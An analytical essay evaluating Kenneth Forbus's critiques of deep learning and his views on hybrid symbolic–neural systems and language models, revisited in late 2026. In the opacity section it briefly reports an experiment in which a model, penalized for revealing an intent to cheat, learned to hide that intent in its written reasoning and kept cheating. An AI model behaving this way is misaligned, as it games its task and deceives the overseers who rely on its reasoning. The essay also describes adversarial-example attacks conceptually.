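Training a language model takes an enormous amount of data, but it happens once. The model can then pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, as the small models in the letter-string experiments did when they largely learned a rule from two examples. In the 2021 chapter, Forbus observes that a human assistant can learn a routine office task without hundreds of training examples. People now give language models such tasks with a written instruction and often no examples. The large models have largely met his challenge if data efficiency means the number of examples a new task requires, but if it includes all their training data, they are as far from human efficiency as AlphaGo was.

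The same choice affects the figures for Forbus's programs. Companion starts with the hand-written knowledge in Cyc, and the decades of work behind it do not count as training examples. The sketch recognizer had no such store of facts about digits, but the count of ten examples per digit leaves out its designers' work. They chose eight possible ways to describe a shape after looking at the datasets, and set the thresholds for dividing shapes into segments by experimenting on pilot data.

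In 2017 Forbus and his colleagues argued that every learning system of the time depended on experts, who prepared the data, chose how to represent it, adjusted the settings and repeated the cycle many times. They also stress that their matching, retrieval and generalization programs work unmodified from one task to the next, and Gentner and Forbus say other programs now compute most of the inputs. These are fair replies to the charge that his group tailors each program to its test, but they don't measure how much the built-in knowledge contributes. A fair comparison would have to count the knowledge each system started with, and it's not obvious how to convert hand-written facts into training examples.

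The objection about data is still strong when applied to how people learn. A child does not read billions of words before learning to talk, so a network trained on that much text is a poor account of how the child learned, even if it needs few examples later.

### Learning one example at a time

Forbus treats incremental learning and the amount of data as separate issues. When SAGE receives a new example, it updates the relevant concept. Forbus and colleagues argue that systems that build vectors from a body of text need all the text in advance and must be retrained to add a new term. They do not count starting a new system with existing vectors as incremental learning. Gentner and Forbus (2025) still say that deep learning "operates offline".

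His group's recent tests do not measure this advantage. Forbus and colleagues ran all the experiments in *Hybrid primal sketch* in batches, with the training data available from the start, because the neural networks could not learn incrementally.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, as Forbus would expect, but the model can use a new word or rule as soon as someone types it into the prompt. It loses the rule when that text is no longer in its input, unless other software saves the text and supplies it again. Developers can also continue training the model on new material, but this can damage what it learned before. Language models can therefore use new information one item at a time, but they do not steadily build lasting knowledge the way people and SAGE do.

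### Brittleness

Forbus's best-known examples of brittleness come from vision. An image classifier computes its answer from the brightness of each pixel, so anyone who has its weights can calculate which way to change each pixel to make the answer worse. If they change every pixel very slightly in that way, the picture looks the same to a person, but the effects add up over thousands of pixels and the network gives it a different label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

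Other experimenters started with random noise and kept adjusting it to raise a network's confidence, until the network identified what looks like static to people as a cheetah. Another team put a few small patches on a stop sign, and a network mistook it for a speed limit sign.

Text systems had similar trouble. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang misled reading-comprehension systems by adding irrelevant information to the passages, which a human reader would have ignored. A year later, Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton found that such systems could sometimes pick the right answers almost as well without seeing the questions. Forbus blames the tests as well as the systems, because multiple-choice questions let a program succeed by learning which words in a passage tend to go with which answers. The 2017 article also cites other researchers' work on image captioning, in which up to 80% of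 one system's captions appeared word for word in its training data.

Human vision makes mistakes too, but Forbus says that our illusions are "nothing like these misperceptions". People may misjudge the length of a line, but they don't see a cheetah in static. This is good evidence that the networks he describes do not see as we do. However, the comparison is not quite even, because an attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate the worst possible change to an image, and nobody can do that for a brain.

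Forbus has not shown that his own approach is immune to brittleness. Chen and colleagues open their paper with adversarial examples but never test their program on any. The program makes odd mistakes, such as confusing 2 with 5 because it sometimes divides both into a top curve and a bottom curve. It also mistakes some 9s for 4s because both have a closed loop at the top. A small gap in that loop could presumably change the program's whole description of the digit. Forbus's group has also admitted that rule-based language systems are brittle.

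The newer evidence is mixed. Moving the blank in the digit matrices was enough to make GPT-4 perform worse, and irrelevant words badly impaired the performance of GPT-4 and Claude 3 in experiments by Musker and colleagues. Jia and Liang had found a similar effect of irrelevant text seven years and several generations of models earlier. The food-web pilot found a milder problem when the experimenters gave the models a list of the text labels in each diagram. This should have helped, but CogVLM 2's score fell by 3.7 points. Most of the other models improved, and the two that also got worse lost only 0.2 points.

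These models all date from around 2024. They show that brittleness persisted after the image classifiers in Forbus's chapter and wasn't limited to images. We can't tell from them how often the much stronger models of late 2026 fail in the same way. A model that can finish a long programming task must tolerate a good deal of irrelevant detail, but it could still fail on an input designed to mislead it.

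### Opacity

Forbus calls a model inspectable if a person can read what it has learned. For example, *Hybrid primal sketch* describes what SAGE learned about the relation "wears" from photographs: the thing worn overlaps the person, is small compared with the person, and is most likely to be pants, shoes, jeans or shorts. A reader can see at once that this describes the photographs reasonably well but is a poor definition of wearing.

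The link-plausibility program also gives reasons for individual answers by listing the three chains of facts with the greatest weight. It concluded that Saddam Hussein was Qusay Hussein's parent because Saddam was married to Qusay's mother and was the parent of Uday, who had the same mother. It also correctly inferred a Serbian writer's religion from the religion of other Serbs. A reader can see that this answer rests on a generalization about an ethnic group and decide how far to trust it. Liang and Forbus wrote the English versions of these explanations by hand, since the program only listed the facts.

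Inspectability also makes errors easier to repair, the benefit Forbus emphasizes in the OECD chapter. Chen and colleagues could trace the confusion of 2 and 5 to the step that divides up the shapes. With LeNet-5, they would have had only the wrong answer and a large set of weights. This benefit may shrink as the programs grow. Nobody can read 2 million concepts, the group's lower estimate of how many a person has, though a developer could still look up the few involved in a particular error.

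Forbus concedes that people are often opaque too. We can't explain how we recognize a face, and cognitive psychologists have to infer how a practised skill works from people's timing and errors. He writes that measuring performance is often enough for skills. He wants explanations mainly in fields like science, engineering, law and medicine, where practitioners must justify their conclusions, and he accepts that even experts there rely on knowledge they struggle to put into words. In 2017 he and his colleagues speculated that people may be unable to explain many of their rapid judgments because the brain uses distributed representations for them. If so, the opacity of neural networks is a practical problem but doesn't count against them as models of the mind.

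Interpretability researchers have tried to remove this opacity by working out what happens inside trained networks, but they have not produced anything as readable as SAGE's descriptions. The researchers who reported a symbolic reasoning circuit in small language models, for instance, had to locate it by experiment, and they found a set of components rather than a sentence stating the rule. Forbus is therefore still right that nobody can simply read what a network has learned, although "uninspectable", his group's word for such models, is now too strong.

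Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this may not be the kind of explanation Forbus wants, even if it appears to be. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, researchers penalized a model for revealing in its reasoning that it meant to cheat on a task. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating, so its reasoning looked better but was less informative.

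In Forbus's programs, the facts in an explanation are the ones that produced the answer, so deleting one can change the result. A language model's written reasoning may influence its answer, but the computation takes place in the network's weights and internal activity, and the text can leave out factors that affected the answer. People also give sincere reasons for their choices that turn out not to be the real ones. This similarity makes the models' behaviour seem less alien, but it doesn't help an engineer find out why a system failed.

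## What he says about hybrids and large language models

Despite these objections, Forbus uses neural networks in his own programs and has never argued that AI should do without them. He disagrees with their advocates about which part of a system should do the reasoning. He returned to the subject several times between 2017 and December 2025, as language models went from a research topic to an everyday tool.

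### Aether and epicycles

In 2017, Forbus and colleagues argued that explaining human thought requires relational representations, but added that this "does not imply that they are sufficient". Analogy combined with statistics over structured descriptions might explain all of human thought, in which case vectors would be only a useful engineering approximation. Or people might also use distributed representations.

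They used Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) to explore how people might use both relations and vectors. They suspected that people align relations in both kinds of thinking. Vectors might underlie some snap judgments and guide deliberate reasoning by helping people choose which rule to try next. They called the idea about rules "more of a stretch" because statistics attached to the rules might serve the same purpose.

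Forbus and colleagues had some evidence that hybrid systems work. Their group had combined a version of SME with word2vec, a program that turns each word into a vector based on the words that appear near it. The combined system achieved state-of-the-art results on a paraphrase-recognition test, even though they doubted that word2vec judges similarity the way people do. They also pointed to Watson, the IBM program that beat top human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because one of its scoring methods was essentially SME with added scores for word similarity. But those scores came from WordNet, which people compiled by hand, so Watson is weaker evidence for using vectors.

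The article ends with a reply to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said in a talk that symbols were "the luminiferous aether of cognitive science" and that "thought vectors" would replace them. The aether was an invisible substance that physicists once believed carried light waves, until they found they could do without it. Forbus and colleagues replied that distributed representations are the epicycles of cognitive science, referring to the extra circles that astronomers added to planetary orbits to keep the Earth at the centre. They then acknowledged that both comparisons "might be too harsh".

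Forbus's comparison suits his argument because epicycles predicted the positions of the planets fairly accurately but failed to explain their motion. The success of language models since 2017 therefore doesn't refute the comparison, though it makes Hinton's confidence in vectors look better founded as a judgment about engineering.

Forbus and colleagues also proposed going beyond a partnership. They suggested that SME could do for relational representations what the dot product does for feature vectors, and conjectured that many machine-learning methods could be rebuilt to work on relations. Their link-plausibility program, which combined SAGE with a statistical classifier, was an early attempt at this. In 2017, then, Forbus considered symbols essential but not vectors, and he hoped to use machine-learning methods, possibly without neural networks.

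### Three revolutions and a fourth to come

In the 2021 chapter for the OECD, Forbus is more generous to deep learning, partly because he is discussing what AI can do rather than how people think. He counts an advance as a revolution only if it radically improves what machines can do, is widely used and brings significant benefits. He says deep learning meets this standard, as do knowledge graphs (large symbolic collections of facts) and automated reasoning.

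Google's knowledge graph held 70 billion facts about more than a billion things, far beyond what anyone could memorize. But Forbus points out that such graphs rarely contain knowledge tied to sight and touch, memories of particular experiences, or general rules for drawing new conclusions. His examples of reasoning include model checkers, programs that search the possible sequences of events in a system for bugs. Amazon's engineers used one to find faults that might appear only after more than 30 events in a row. He compared people with the AI systems of the time as follows:

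| Dimension of reasoning | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (number of steps) | Medium | Very high |
| Types of knowledge | Many | Few |
| Breadth of knowledge | Wide | Narrow |
| Flexibility | High | Low |

He wrote that asking whether people could match the machines' depth was like asking whether they could outrun a car. People were still better at common sense, and at turning an everyday situation into a problem that professional methods can solve. He expected AI to take over more professional reasoning next. This had already begun in engineering, because so much of it is mathematical, while medicine and law seemed to depend more on experience.

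Language models had little to do with these ratings. GPT-3 had appeared the year before, and Forbus mentioned it mainly as an example of a system that needs too much data. He granted that its text sometimes "looks locally plausible" but called it "often globally incoherent", with statements that were often "simply wrong". He based this on more than 150 tests by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, and warned that AI systems easily fool people. His criticism of GPT-3 was fair, but the tests could not show whether larger models would have the same faults.

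Forbus thought that AI systems still needed people to build and maintain them after all three revolutions. He called the deployed systems pipelines, meaning machines that engineers design for a particular range of tasks. Engineers must keep adjusting them and replacing the parts that stop working well. He estimated that an assistant like Alexa probably needed hundreds to thousands of people for this. That might be affordable for one product that millions of people share, but not for assistants that each adapt to one person's life and work.

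Forbus said that pipelines lack agency. A system with agency would set its own learning goals, decide what data it needs and maintain itself for years, as a living organism does. He called the effort to build such systems integrated intelligence and predicted that it would be the fourth revolution. He expected it to draw on cognitive architectures like Companion, though none was yet used widely enough to count as a revolution.

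The complaint about maintenance applies to symbolic AI too, since people also decide what goes into a knowledge graph. Forbus treats the approaches in this chapter as complements. He says deep learning helps build knowledge graphs and pick promising steps in a chain of reasoning, and knowledge graphs help deep learning systems reason.

### BERT inside Companion

In *Using Large Language Models in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, Nakos and Forbus (2023) report an experiment, first published in 2021, in which a Companion learned general facts by reading Simple English Wikipedia with help from BERT. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained largely by having it predict words missing from a text.

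A rule-based parser first turned each sentence into symbolic descriptions, often several. For "Male deer have antlers", the parser couldn't determine whether the deer owned the antlers, ate them, gave birth to them or held them as an opinion. A version of BERT trained to classify word meanings gave ownership a score of 0.998 out of 1.

The Companion then looked for an analogy with a sentence it had already learned from. It had matched "Bees also have a stinger at the back of the abdomen" to a fact about the body parts of bees, so it proposed by analogy that antlers are a body part of male deer. Finally, a second version of BERT, trained on facts from Companion's knowledge base, judged whether each proposed fact was plausible, and the system discarded those that weren't. The researchers estimated precision, the share of extracted facts that were correct:

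| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| BERT alone | 20.8% |
| Analogy alone | 45.7% |
| Analogy, with BERT as a filter | 71.4% |

On its own, BERT was also limited to simple facts that link two things, while the analogy method could produce facts that contain other facts.

The result is good evidence that the combination beat either part, and that the analogy program did more than make minor corrections to BERT's output. But more than a quarter of the surviving facts were still wrong, and precision doesn't measure how many true facts the filter discarded. The yield may also have been small. *Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture* (2025), by Nakos and Forbus, reports 976 facts from 2,679 articles, or about one fact for every three articles. Their 2023 paper reports a total of 66,649 facts, so the two papers are evidently counting different things.

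BERT was five years old when the 2023 paper came out, and it is a poor stand-in for the models of 2026 because it scores and labels text but does not follow instructions or write at length. Its 20.8% result therefore doesn't indicate how well a current model would do if asked to read the same articles and write down the facts. The experiment also doesn't show that a current model would benefit from the analogy step. In the group's later food-web pilot, the strongest general model gained almost nothing from the Northwestern system's help.

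Forbus's group had a practical reason to want language models, which could simplify text before a rule-based parser reads it. Nakos and Forbus admit that unusual spelling, long sentences and rare words can defeat even an advanced parser of this kind. Until recently, the group's reading experiments had relied on English that people had simplified by hand, which doesn't scale. When the researchers gave Microsoft's Bing a sentence about heat flowing from a hot brick to the cold ground, it produced four short sentences and kept the causal link between them.

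An LLM did less well with a legal text. When it simplified a case summary, it left out that the officers who forced their way into a home had a warrant. A program reasoning from the simplified version might conclude that the search was illegal. Nakos and Forbus describe this as a personal experiment and do not name the model, so the example illustrates a serious kind of error but does not show how common it is.

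They also considered having an LLM translate English directly into Companion's symbolic notation, bypassing the parser. This would be difficult because the notation has over 26,000 relations, and it would lose the parser's inspectable steps. That Forbus considered it shows he was prepared to let a neural network handle all the language understanding, as long as the reasoning remained symbolic.

### Components, but not a basis

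In May 2024, Forbus spoke on a panel of the National Science Board, which oversees the main US funder of basic science. He wrote on one slide that "AI ≠ Generative AI", and that language models were "more likely to be components of cognitive architectures than a basis for architectures themselves". He still described three current revolutions and a fourth to come. About a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT, he described deep learning narrowly in his slides, listing uses such as speech and facial recognition, and tasks in "low-risk settings".

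He asked for investment in human-like methods of learning and reasoning, and in an open knowledge network for common sense. The network would be a shared store of symbolic facts that could also express what might or must be true. According to the National Science Board's *Approved Minutes Plenary Open Session 488th Meeting* (2024), he chose the knowledge network when a member asked the panellists what they would scale up first. He also said that AI systems must share our moral and social norms, and that AI should "augment, not replace" people.

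Forbus does not explain on the slides why a language model could not be the basis of an architecture. His other work suggests that trust is part of the reason. In their 2025 article on knowledge autonomy, Nakos and Forbus discuss how a Companion should treat unreliable sources, such as ignorant or deceitful users and inaccurate webpages. They call LLMs "the extreme case" because the models generate plausible text with "no specific grounding in reality". This view is in some tension with the BERT experiment, which used a language model to decide which facts the Companion should believe.

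In December 2025, Gentner and Forbus wrote that whether generative AI can handle analogy without a symbolic partner "remains an open question at this point". Forbus had said something very similar in 2017, several generations of language models earlier, so the sentence doesn't seem to be a concession to them. In the 2017 article, he and his colleagues argued that distributed representations were insufficient to explain human thought. But after describing evidence that networks often don't learn what researchers think they learn, they called it "an open question at this point" whether distributed representations could overcome such problems.

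Whether language models can do analogy depends on what counts as doing it. They can solve analogy problems at least some of the time, as Musker and colleagues and others found. The evidence is less favourable if doing analogy means applying a pattern in unfamiliar domains as reliably as people do. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, report that children and adults easily applied what they knew to unfamiliar domains, while the LLMs they tested did not. Gentner and Forbus do not state which standard they mean.

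Forbus also sat on a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened to assess the future of AI research. In a survey for the panel's report, AAAI (2025) asked researchers how much symbolic AI human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said that at least half of the techniques involved would have to be symbolic, though it is unclear what half of a system's techniques means. Other panel members led the chapter on reasoning, so the report is not a statement of Forbus's own views. Still, many researchers in early 2025 shared his view that neural networks would need a good deal of symbolic help.

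### The 2021 ratings in late 2026

Forbus's "very high" rating for depth has held up best of his four ratings, but it now applies to systems he did not have in mind. In 2021 the deep reasoners were symbolic programs like model checkers. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

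Forbus's verdict of "globally incoherent" on GPT-3 does not apply to its successors, because a long proof that passes Lean's checks cannot be globally incoherent. The new construction is also evidence against the "low" rating for flexibility, at least in mathematics.

Forbus could fairly reply that Lean is a symbolic program, so a proof it checks is the work of a hybrid. But the AI came up with the Unique Games argument and Lean verified it, whereas in his BERT experiment the symbolic program proposed facts and the neural network filtered them. The proof supports his belief that the two approaches work well together, but not his expectation that the language model would have the smaller role.

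"Narrow" no longer describes AI's breadth of knowledge well, since one language model can discuss law, write software and work on mathematics. The rating for types of knowledge is harder to judge, because current models handle images as well as text but don't build up a lasting memory of their own experiences as people do. Forbus considered such memories important for professional judgment.

His rating has the most support on flexibility outside mathematics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This roughly fits Forbus's expectation that mathematical professional work would be easier to automate than work that depends on experience. But Kapoor and his colleagues also expect capabilities to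 keep improving quickly, and the gap does not show that symbolic representations would close it.

His complaint about agency needs a different test. Forbus suggested in 2021 that researchers could approximate agency by giving systems a range of complex problems of increasing difficulty. The evaluator METR does something similar when it measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and METR also found progress on tasks that are hard to score.

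Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization, which make up much of the engineers' work in Forbus's pipelines, so it is getting harder to argue that only people can maintain AI systems. But Forbus wanted a system that would decide for itself what to learn and maintain its own knowledge, ultimately for decades, and a model can complete a 27-hour task set by someone else without doing either.

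Companion doesn't meet this standard yet. Nakos and Forbus acknowledge that Companions have mostly learned within particular experiments, which left few lasting changes in their shared knowledge base. They have built a chatbot that gathers some information by itself, reading the website of Northwestern's computer science department every night and remembering what its users like to eat and drink.
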